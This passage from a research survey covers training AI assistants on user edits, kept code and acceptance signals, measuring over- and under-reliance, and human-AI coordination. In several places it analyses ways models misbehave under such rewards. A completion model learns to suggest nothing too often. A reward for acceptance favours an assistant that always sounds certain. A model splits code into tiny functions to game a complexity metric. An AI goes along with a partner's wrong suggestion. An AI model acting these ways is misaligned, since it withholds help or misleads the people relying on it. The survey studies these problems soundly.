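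Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. The researchers expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer because users would judge a finished piece of work rather than a single change.

### What an edit reveals

An acceptance or rejection gives one bit of information, while an edit also shows where the work fell short and what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for learning from edits to ordinary writing, one of the few examples outside programming.

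PRELUDE assumes that each user's edits reflect hidden preferences, such as bullet points for notes or a casual tone with friends. The aim is to reduce the total size of the user's edits over time. The size of an edit is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the assistant's draft into the user's version.

The researchers' algorithm, CIPHER, learns these preferences without retraining the model. After a user makes a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would best explain it. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds up to five similar past requests, combines their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user changes little or nothing in the response, CIPHER saves the combined description with the new request. Gao and colleagues note that retraining a model for each of millions of users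 would be expensive and could undo the results of safety testing. Users can also read the descriptions and correct what the system has inferred about them.

CIPHER was tested over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 rounds of writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences varied with the source of the document, which the assistant wasn't told. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Methods that inferred one general preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20 to 35%, presumably because a preference that suits some documents, such as bullet points, doesn't suit others, such as children's stories.

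The checks with people were small. Three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the assistant was given the true preference. Because the preferences were assigned, the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would infer people's own.

An edit alone may not show why the user made it or how much it matters. Suppose the tenant changes "May" to "March" in her letter because the boiler broke in March, and also replaces the closing line with a friendlier one. The first edit changes one token, while the second might change twelve. A system that minimises editing would treat the closing line as the bigger problem, although only the date is likely to matter in a dispute. The date is also specific to this letter, so an algorithm that infers a preference from every edit might mistake a factual correction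 for a general preference.

Unedited text is even more ambiguous. A user may leave a paragraph alone because it is good, because she didn't read it, or because she has given up. PRELUDE gives any unedited draft the best possible score, even if the user abandoned it, as the tenant did with her letter.

### Learning from the code that users leave behind

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly on the final versions produced by users of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use CodeBuddy each day, and each triggers an average of 273 completion requests.

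For each request, Echo records the code just before and after the cursor and tracks what appears between them. The developer might accept the suggestion, edit it or write something else. When she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats whatever is now in the gap as the correct answer. A language model trims this to the next logical step, because the gap may contain an hour's work, which is far too long for a suggestion. Other filters remove invalid code, passwords and personal information. The researchers then train the completion model to reproduce what remains.

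Echo makes better use of rejections than Tab's reward does. If a developer rejects a suggestion and types six lines instead, Tab's reward marks the suggestion as wrong, while Echo gives the model the six lines. Echo can also learn from older records, because a developer's solution is still useful after the model has changed.

Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, for example when the developer is deleting code. With 50,000 training examples, the best mix was about one example with no suggestion for every ten with code. A higher share of empty examples made the model too reluctant to suggest code. As with Composer's questions, a model can learn to hold back too often, because holding back is easy and seldom wrong.

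Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code that the AI had written rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6% and the AI's share from 36.1% to 40.6%. In relative terms, acceptance rose by 39% inside the company and 50% outside, but the AI's share rose by only 9% and 13%. The researchers were improving several parts of the system during that time, so the internal figures don't isolate the effect of any one part.

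Dong and colleagues describe the code that developers leave behind as "verified", which is too strong. A developer may move to another file because she has finished or because she wants to look something up. They acknowledge that the code may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround. A model trained to imitate it will learn the workaround. Dong and colleagues also give less weight to edits that the model rates as very unlikely, such as large pasted blocks. This reduces some noise, but it may also weaken the training signal from knowledge that the model lacked.

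### When more code doesn't mean more software

All of these signals come from early in a piece of software's life. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives an idea of how much judgments of the work can change later. It studies the effects of AI coding tools, rather than methods for training them, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

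For each developer who began using a tool, they found a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier and compared the two over time. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30, after the initial enthusiasm had passed. The table shows the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and of agents that work alongside the developer. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and developers open a pull request to have others review changes before merging them.

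| Record | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of agents working alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30% when they include the effect of a third kind of tool, agents that work alone. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because these agents can't release software themselves and so add only to commits. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

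Which tool looks better can also depend on whether one counts commits or releases. Developers who adopted OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits and those who adopted GitHub's agent made 43% more, but the researchers couldn't distinguish either tool's effect on releases from zero. Adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Different tools attract different developers, however, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the tools.

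The study is observational, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a big project. To check for this, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. Adopters of one had no lasting rise in commits, and adopters of the other had a 23% rise, compared with 109% for adopters of agents that work alongside the user.

They attribute the gap to bottlenecks, since writing code faster doesn't help much if people still have to review it, test the product and decide when it is ready. So the extra code isn't necessarily bad. A similar gap appears after release, however. The number of new apps grew, sharply in two of the four marketplaces they examined, but the apps' total use in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover software that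 companies write for internal use.

Rewarding a coding model for lines of code could make its code long-winded. Rewarding commits would encourage it to split one change into five. Jackson and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve a measure of complexity. Rewarding releases would come closer to what people want but make learning extremely slow.

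Learning from whether developers release software can be much slower than learning from whether they keep a model's edits. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a better model raises the share of edits that persist from 80% to 82%. By the usual statistical standards, an A/B test would need about 6,000 edits from each version to detect this reliably. If the same improvement raised a developer's chance of releasing something in a given week only from 10% to 10.1%, because releases depend on so much else, the test would need about 1.4 million developer-weeks for each version. Training on releases has the same problem, and it also requires working out which of thousands of edits helped.

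Neither Cursor nor Tencent's team describes training on releases or on how well the finished software works. It seems sensible to train on the early records and use the later ones as a check. For example, a company could follow a random sample of accepted code for six months and see whether the suggestions with the highest rewards needed fewer repairs. If they didn't, a higher acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the code had improved.

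### Work that leaves the assistant's view

There is little evidence from outside programming. The shopping agents in the previous section learned from purchases, and CIPHER learned from edits to emails and summaries, though the edits were simulated. Evidence is scarce partly because the assistant's records end when a user copies the work into another program. If the tenant changes half of her letter in her email program, or never sends it, the developers don't find out. An assistant inside the email program could record her edits and whether she sent the letter, but not whether the landlord agreed.

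The other reason is that code has to run. A developer who keeps a broken function will often get an error message soon afterwards, so keeping code is some evidence that it works. A misleading paragraph in a report produces no such error. Dong and colleagues hope to extend Echo to creative work by counting an output as successful if the user ultimately adopts it. Adoption would give the model a target for style, but it would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it is for code.

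### What users agree to

People who rate an answer know they are giving feedback, but someone who deletes a line of code is probably thinking only about the code. Whether the company is allowed to learn from the deletion depends on a setting that the user may have seen once or never.

GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on data from people with individual Copilot plans unless they opted out. The data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you", the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the way people move through a project. It can include code from private projects while someone is using Copilot, but not code that is only in storage. Business plans are exempt. The company says that it started using data from Microsoft employees during the previous year, and that acceptance rates had risen in several programming languages.

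Other companies set different defaults:

- In Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company promises not to train on customers' data if they switch on "Privacy Mode". If they switch it off, it may use their code, prompts and "editor actions" to train its models.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asks people to opt in. But an employer can opt in on behalf of its staff, who then can't change the setting themselves.
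- The code editor Zed stores a conversation only if the user rates a response, and tells users that rating is how they opt in.

An individual's choice can also affect other people, because code often belongs to an employer or a group. In response to GitHub's change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use individual Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

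These rules affect what the models learn as well as people's privacy. Because of GitHub's exemption, its new data will come mostly from individuals, whose projects may differ from those of large companies with strict review. Zed's rule limits its data to people who give ratings, so it loses the main advantage of workflow data, which is that it includes people who never give feedback. An opt-out includes many more of these people, but some only because they never noticed the setting.

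Users can also permit a company to use their data without understanding how it will be used. Cursor users can read in the privacy overview that the company may train on their actions in the editor, but they would have to read its research posts to learn that ignoring a suggestion can count against it, or that keeping an edit can count in its favour.

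## Training for calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance depends on whether people are right to accept an assistant's suggestions. A log can show that a programmer accepted a suggestion, but not whether she was right to. An assistant can influence reliance through its wording, for example by sounding certain about a guess, so developers can train it to encourage calibrated reliance. This requires a reward that is high when people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

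### Four cases and two rates

Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, then sees a different one from an AI. She can switch to the AI's answer or keep her own, and the AI can be right or wrong:

| | Doctor switches | Doctor keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, turn two of these cases into rates:

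over-reliance rate = switches to a wrong AI answer / disagreements where the AI was wrong

under-reliance rate = refusals of a right AI answer / disagreements where the AI was right

Some measures of reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because people then almost always keep their answer. When there are more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Switching from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis then counts as over-reliance, although it doesn't lower accuracy.

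Now suppose people make 100 decisions with two options each. Their first answer always differs from the AI's, and the AI is right 60 times. Developers compare three versions of the assistant that give the same answers but express doubt differently:

| Version | Switches when AI is right (of 60) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 40) | Acceptance | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
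|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Expresses doubt mostly when wrong | 45 | 10 | 55% | 75 | 25% | 25% |
| Expresses doubt at random | 33 | 22 | 55% | 51 | 55% | 45% |

Rewarding an assistant when people accept its answers favours the version that always sounds certain, because people accept 100% of its answers and only 55% of those from the version with well-placed doubts. However, people make 75 correct decisions with the version that has well-placed doubts and 60 with the one that always sounds certain, so a reward for correct decisions favours the former. Both well-placed and random doubts earn the same reward for acceptance, although people make 24 more correct decisions when the doubts are well placed.

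But a reward for correct decisions can still favour blind acceptance if the AI is accurate enough. If it were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, people who always switched to its answer would get 80 right, while people with the 25% error rates in the table would get 75. Developers who care only about these decisions might be happy with that, but nobody would catch the AI's 20 mistakes.

### Why the first answer matters

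If a doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one, she may have switched to it, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. Researchers can tell which happened only if they recorded her diagnosis before she saw the AI's.

Leaving it out can distort the rates badly. Suppose the people in the second row of the table also made 100 decisions on which they agreed with the AI from the start, 10 of them wrongly. The AI would then be wrong in 50 of the 200 decisions, and people would end up with its wrong answer in 20 of those 50. A developer who saw only the final answers might report an over-reliance rate of 40%, when the true rate is 25%. People who often make the same mistakes as the AI would appear especially over-reliant.

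Ordinary logs seldom record what a user would have answered before seeing the assistant's advice. Someone who asks about a rash usually hasn't written down a diagnosis, and may not have one. Researchers get around this by asking people to answer before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this procedure. It works well in experiments but would make an everyday assistant tiresome. It may also change what it measures, because someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Developers could instead hide the advice from a random group of users. This would show how often people are right without it, but not which of the users who saw it changed their minds.

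Reliance is also harder to judge when the help is open-ended. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a user keeps four paragraphs of a model's report, she may be right to rely on three of them but not on the one with a false figure. If she asks whether to leave her partner, there may be no agreed right answer. The methods below therefore mostly use questions with known answers.

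### Rewarding text that leads to good forecasts

If an assistant sounds equally sure of everything, people can't decide sensibly when to follow it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to express its confidence in words, and judge the result by what readers come to believe. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text leads that reader to make well-calibrated forecasts. For example, answers that the reader gives a 40% chance of being right should be right 40% of the time.

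The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer:

reward = log(reader's probability for the correct answer)

Suppose a patient has condition A or B, and A is correct in 60% of such cases. Here is how three ways of writing the clinical note would score on average:

| What the note conveys | Reader's probability for A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, almost certainly | 99% | −1.85 |
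| A with 60% confidence, otherwise B | 60% | −0.67 |
| A or B, equally likely | 50% | −0.69 |

The certain note earns a slightly higher reward when A is correct, but a huge penalty when B is correct (log 0.01 = −4.61). The average reward is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Vague hedging also lowers the average reward. If the model could learn enough to be right 90% of the time and conveyed this accurately, its average reward would rise to −0.33.

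Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First, they had the model write many paragraphs on the same subject and another language model summarise them. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same group as the answer to a music question, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO. The researchers turned each of a set of trivia questions into a broad request, such as a request for a paragraph on the topic. The model wrote its paragraph without the question. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to list possible answers to the question and give each a probability, and the logarithm above became the reward. Since any claim in the paragraph might affect the reader's answers, the model had to learn to express suitable confidence throughout.

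They compared this with training the same model only to include correct answers. Accuracy was about the same or better, and readers' confidence matched their accuracy significantly more closely. This was measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between how sure readers are and how often they are right. If readers are 80% sure of a set of answers and 60% are correct, the gap is 20 points. The improvement held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. It also held for short biographies, a task the model had not been trained on.

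A model could get a perfect calibration score by always expressing confidence equal to its average accuracy, but that confidence would be useless for spotting errors. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model conveyed a wide range of confidence levels.

However, they told readers to ignore what they already knew, so their test measures whether the text communicates the model's uncertainty, but not whether people weigh it sensibly against their own judgement. For example, a doctor who is 90% sure of B should probably not switch to A just because a note gives A a 60% chance.

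### Adjusting to the user's trust

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not be enough for people to rely on an AI appropriately. Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors advice from a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy. The doctors' reliance (what they did with the advice) still varied with their trust (their belief that the AI would help). When they reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

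Each participant worked through 30 problems. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned who was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors chose among four diagnoses, while laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions with two options. Each experimental group had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. On the science questions, the researchers also tested an overconfident AI.

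The assistant then adapted to the latest trust rating. If trust was below 5, it added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation in advance.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Reasons for doubt at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main error it targets | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
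| Both error rates added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 8–20% at high trust, 10–19% at low trust | |

These comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust when the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Explanations can change people's trust, so the groups compared may differ in more than the help they received. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, so some of its benefit may come from the wait. At high trust, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced errors. At low trust, a false message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect.

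Giving doctors supporting explanations on every problem made their decisions less accurate, possibly because they also saw many persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Results were also mixed in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no clear effect.

An everyday assistant would have to work without a trust rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

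### Learning which kind of help to give

Srinivasan and Thomason chose their rules and thresholds by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn such rules from records of past decisions. This is offline reinforcement learning, meaning that the policy learns from a fixed set of data without trying out new actions on people. The policy here doesn't write text. It chooses among four kinds of help:

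- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation and explanation that appear only if the person clicks for them

Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises would suit a fictional person better. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do pilates rather than running. To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then trained policies with this reward:

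reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

The policy maximises accuracy on the current question when λ = 0 and what people learn when λ = 1. The researchers measured learning with later questions on the same concept. In each block of questions, a participant got only one kind of help per concept, so the researchers could attribute a later correct answer to that help.

They trained separate policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and tested them on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, the accuracy policy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 59% right alone and 75% right with the accuracy policy, while the AI alone got 71%. In the second, people with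 a low need for cognition got 77% right with the policy, compared with the AI's 73%. People and the AI together therefore sometimes did better than either alone, which is the main goal of calibrated reliance.

The researchers gave the policy information about whether the AI's answer was right, as a simplified stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, and it learned to withhold many wrong recommendations. No real assistant would have this information, and a developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them instead. With realistic uncertainty estimates, the policy would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice, so the gains would probably be smaller.

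Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment found no significant difference for people with either a low or a high need for cognition. The second experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, which may have left too little time to learn. A policy trained with λ = 0.5 did about as well as the specialised policies on both accuracy and learning, so there was no clear evidence of a trade-off between them.

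The second experiment also complicates the idea that people over-rely because they aren't thinking. People with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw only an explanation than when they always saw a recommendation as well, but they also over-relied more. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of answers that were wrong when the AI gave some help and was wrong. Without an answer from before the AI's help, this measure includes people who would have made the mistake anyway. Including them raises the figures for both groups, but it shouldn't explain the difference between the groups, since people were randomly assigned to them.

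### Protecting judgements that were already right

High average accuracy can hide harm to people who started with the right answer. If an AI corrects 20 mistakes but talks people out of 10 correct answers, there is a net gain of 10 correct answers, even though 10 people ended up worse off. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) set separate limits for the two effects.

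In their method, both the person and the AI give short lists of possible answers. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's list contains the truth but the AI's list leaves it out. Complementarity means that the AI's list supplies the truth when the person's list lacks it. For a single exchange, the requirements are:

P(truth missing from AI's list, given that it is on the person's list) ≤ ε

P(truth on AI's list, given that it is missing from the person's list) ≥ 1 − δ

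A conversation may have several rounds, so users can define more exactly when the limits apply. For example, they could require the AI to keep any answer the person has proposed at least once, or only an answer she has proposed twice in a row.

The AI includes an answer from the person's list if one minus its estimated probability is below a threshold. After each problem, the system learns the truth and adjusts the threshold:

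new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − ε)

The error is 1 if the AI caused counterfactual harm and 0 if it didn't. η sets the size of the adjustment, and the threshold can't fall below zero. Suppose ε is 5% and η is 0.1. An error raises the threshold by 0.095, which makes the AI keep more answers. Each problem without an error lowers it by 0.005, so 19 such problems offset one error. In the long run, errors therefore can't occur on more than one in 20 problems. A second threshold controls complementarity in the same way.

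Noorani and colleagues prove that the average error rate after T problems is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), no matter how the person or the AI behaves. With the numbers above, this bound is 6.1% after 1,000 problems but 60% after 20. The guarantee is therefore useful for a large service but weak for one person's first few hours of use.

The limit for conversations also measures errors as a share of all problems. If people start with the right answer on only 20% of problems, a 5% limit would allow the AI to omit a quarter of their correct answers. An AI could meet both limits by listing every possible answer, so developers need to check that the lists stay short enough to be useful.

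To test the method, the researchers had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in cluttered images, for a total of 1,000 interactions. People saw each image for one second and gave a range of three numbers. They then saw the AI's list and the image again for half a second, and revised their range. The AI responded once more, and they gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI with different limits.

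In the version with a 5% harm limit and a 50% limit on complementarity errors, people who started with the right number abandoned it 35.3% of the time after a harmful omission and 5.1% otherwise. Raising the harm limit to 30% made people abandon right answers more often. In that version, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time if the AI's list included it and 6.4% if it didn't. Harder images, on which both the AI and the person struggled, may explain some of these gaps. But the comparison between randomly assigned versions suggests that changing the limits affects people's decisions.

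The method adjusts the AI's lists during use, without retraining the underlying language model. It needs the person's list in every round and the true answer after every problem. It could suit a clinic that later receives test results, but not a conversation about how to word an apology.

### When following the AI saves effort

Over-reliance can be a reasonable choice, because checking an answer takes time and a small gain in accuracy may not be worth it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even if a person is perfectly rational and knows how accurate she and the AI are.

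Suppose a right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer herself costs λ in effort (a different λ from the one in Buçinca and colleagues' reward). She does best to accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

For example, suppose a right decision earns £10, a wrong one costs £10, and the effort of solving the problem without the AI is equivalent to losing £2. Someone who is right 80% of the time should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right 72% of the time, accepting its answer is worth £4.40 on average (0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10), while solving the problem alone is worth £4.00 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2).

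This is a good objection to treating every accepted error as a failure. An assistant that persuaded her to check everything would improve her decisions but leave her 40p worse off each time. But the calculation depends on who is harmed by the errors. If a doctor saves the effort of checking and a patient is harmed, the best choice for the doctor may be bad overall. The calculation also omits any loss of skill over the following months.

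Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus for solving problems correctly themselves. In the example, a bonus of £2.50 would exactly offset the effort, because she would earn it 80% of the time. They tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 blurry pictures. An AI suggested an answer and gave its confidence, and people could accept the suggestion or choose to solve the picture themselves. There were 60 people in each group:

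| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | – | 3p | 6p |
| Suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every picture greatly reduced how often participants accepted the AI's suggestions, but it also slightly lowered accuracy. Some participants admitted that they chose to solve a picture and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. With the bonus on every picture, 45.4% of answers followed that pattern, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some people will have reached the same answer themselves, but because everyone saw the AI's suggestion first, the study can't show which answers were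 copied. People can therefore rely on the AI a lot even when the acceptance rate is low.

The targeted bonus worked better, particularly on pictures where people usually beat the AI. But people completed fewer pictures. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of pictures completed gives about 15.4 correct pictures per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. This rough estimate suggests that the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the drop in pictures completed.

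An assistant usually can't pay its users to think, but it can make checking easier. If it quotes the clause that supports its reading of a lease, the tenant can compare the two in seconds. Easier checking lowers λ in Holstein and colleagues' formula, which shrinks the range in which accepting a less accurate answer makes sense. Developers could also subtract the time people spend from the reward for correct decisions. That would favour help that makes errors easy to spot over help that makes people check everything.

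### Signs of over-reliance in people's behaviour

If people's actions showed when they were over-relying, developers might not need to ask people for a first answer or a trust rating. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, using a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final work.

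The researchers divided the logs into short segments, grouped similar ones, and looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance. In the trip task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the result, and tended to read the task carefully at the start. In the ranking task, people who over-relied kept returning to the chatbot's answer for each item, up to four times in ten seconds. Others hesitated before questioning the chatbot, then accepted its answer anyway.

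These signs are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers kept 54 of 154 groups of segments, and only 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. One of the resulting patterns is based on nine participants. The patterns also differed between tasks, and people had to install a browser extension to record them. An ordinary chat transcript doesn't show whether someone read the instructions or edited a paragraph after pasting it elsewhere.

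Copying was a bad sign in this study because the answers contained planted errors, but copying a correct paragraph saves time. The study didn't measure under-reliance, so it can't show whether the people who copied less would also have rejected good advice. If developers rewarded an assistant for less copying, it could earn that reward by giving answers that nobody wants to use. It would be safer to have the assistant occasionally ask what the person thinks when they copy heavily, which would at least collect some of the missing first answers.

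## Training for coordination with a human partner

When a person and an AI system do a job together, each must choose actions that fit what the other is about to do. Two competent partners can still fail at this. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor will block each other if both step to the same side to make way.

### Why a strong player can be a poor partner

The best-known experiments on this problem use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some AI cooks by self-play, having them practise with copies of themselves. These cooks scored highly with their copies but much worse with people.

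Suppose, for example, that two cooks have to walk around a central counter, and they deliver ten soups if they go the same way round but only four if they block each other. In self-play, both copies of an AI cook might settle on going clockwise and deliver ten. With people who go clockwise half the time, the same AI cook would average seven. A cook that first waited to see which way its partner went might lose one soup but deliver nine with anyone. That cook would be the better partner for people, but self-play would train it to stop waiting, because two copies that always go clockwise deliver one more soup.

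Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to imitate recorded games between human players, then trained an AI cook with that model as its partner. This cook generally did better with real people than the self-play cooks did. The model was a crude imitation, but its mistakes were more like a person's than those of a self-play partner.

Language models can have the same weakness. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models that did well alone did substantially worse when they had to coordinate with other agents.

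An assistant can also fail by following its partner too readily. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the players must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The AI plans to turn over the U, and its partner suggests turning over the 8 as well. Turning over the 8 is useless, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. They need to turn over the 9, since a vowel behind it would break the rule. An AI that goes along with its partner turns over the 8 instead of the 9.

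Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that standard preference training generally produces a less than ideal collaborator in such situations, unless the reward fully reflects how the partner's suggestions affect the result. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is. Their remedy compares the model's probabilities for its reply with those it would give if the prompt stated that the suggestion won't help. Training penalises the difference, so a suggestion should change the reply only when the change earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. On average, groups with collaborators trained this way were better at reaching a shared understanding of the task. However, an AI agent made the suggestions during training, and people may make different mistakes.

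### Helping with a goal that only the person knows

In Overcooked, both cooks know they want to deliver soup, but an assistant usually has to work out what the person wants while helping. An assistance game describes this situation mathematically. The person and the AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea.

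Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether a woman is making a cake or an omelette, and considers them equally likely. Setting out the cake tins would save her 4 minutes if she is baking, but add 6 minutes of tidying up if she isn't. The expected saving from acting at once is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 minute, so the robot should wait.

Suppose she takes out sugar early 90% of the time when she bakes a cake and 10% of the time when she makes an omelette. If the robot sees the sugar, the probability of a cake rises to 90%, and setting out the tins saves 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 minutes on average. Waiting to see whether she takes out sugar before deciding saves 1.5 minutes on average, because half the time she doesn't and the robot leaves the tins alone. Asking her would tell the robot which dish she is making, but if the interruption takes a minute of her time, asking saves only 0.5 × 4 − 1 =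 1 minute on average, less than watching.

She can also help the robot help her. If she knows it is watching, she may take out the sugar first, ten minutes before she needs it. In ordinary RLHF, people give their judgements before the assistant is in use, and training then treats the reward model's score as the goal. In an assistance game, the AI remains uncertain about the goal while it works, which gives it a reason to wait, ask and accept corrections.

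Solving these games is hard because the AI has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried to do this on a larger scale in *AssistanceZero*. They built a game based on Minecraft in which an AI helps a person build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs she has in mind. Their method extends AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by using a neural network to guide its search through future moves. They added predictions of what the person will do next and what she is trying to build, so the AI can weigh different designs as it searches. For instance, if she removes a block the AI just placed, designs that include that block become less likely.

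In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy examples. But every participant had a definite design to build, and each block either matched it or didn't. Someone writing a speech has no such design, and an assistant can suggest any sequence of words.

### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

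With language models, most work on hidden goals is about clarifying questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

value of a question = average result of asking and then acting − average result of acting now

In both cases, the assistant makes the best use of the information it has. In one example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

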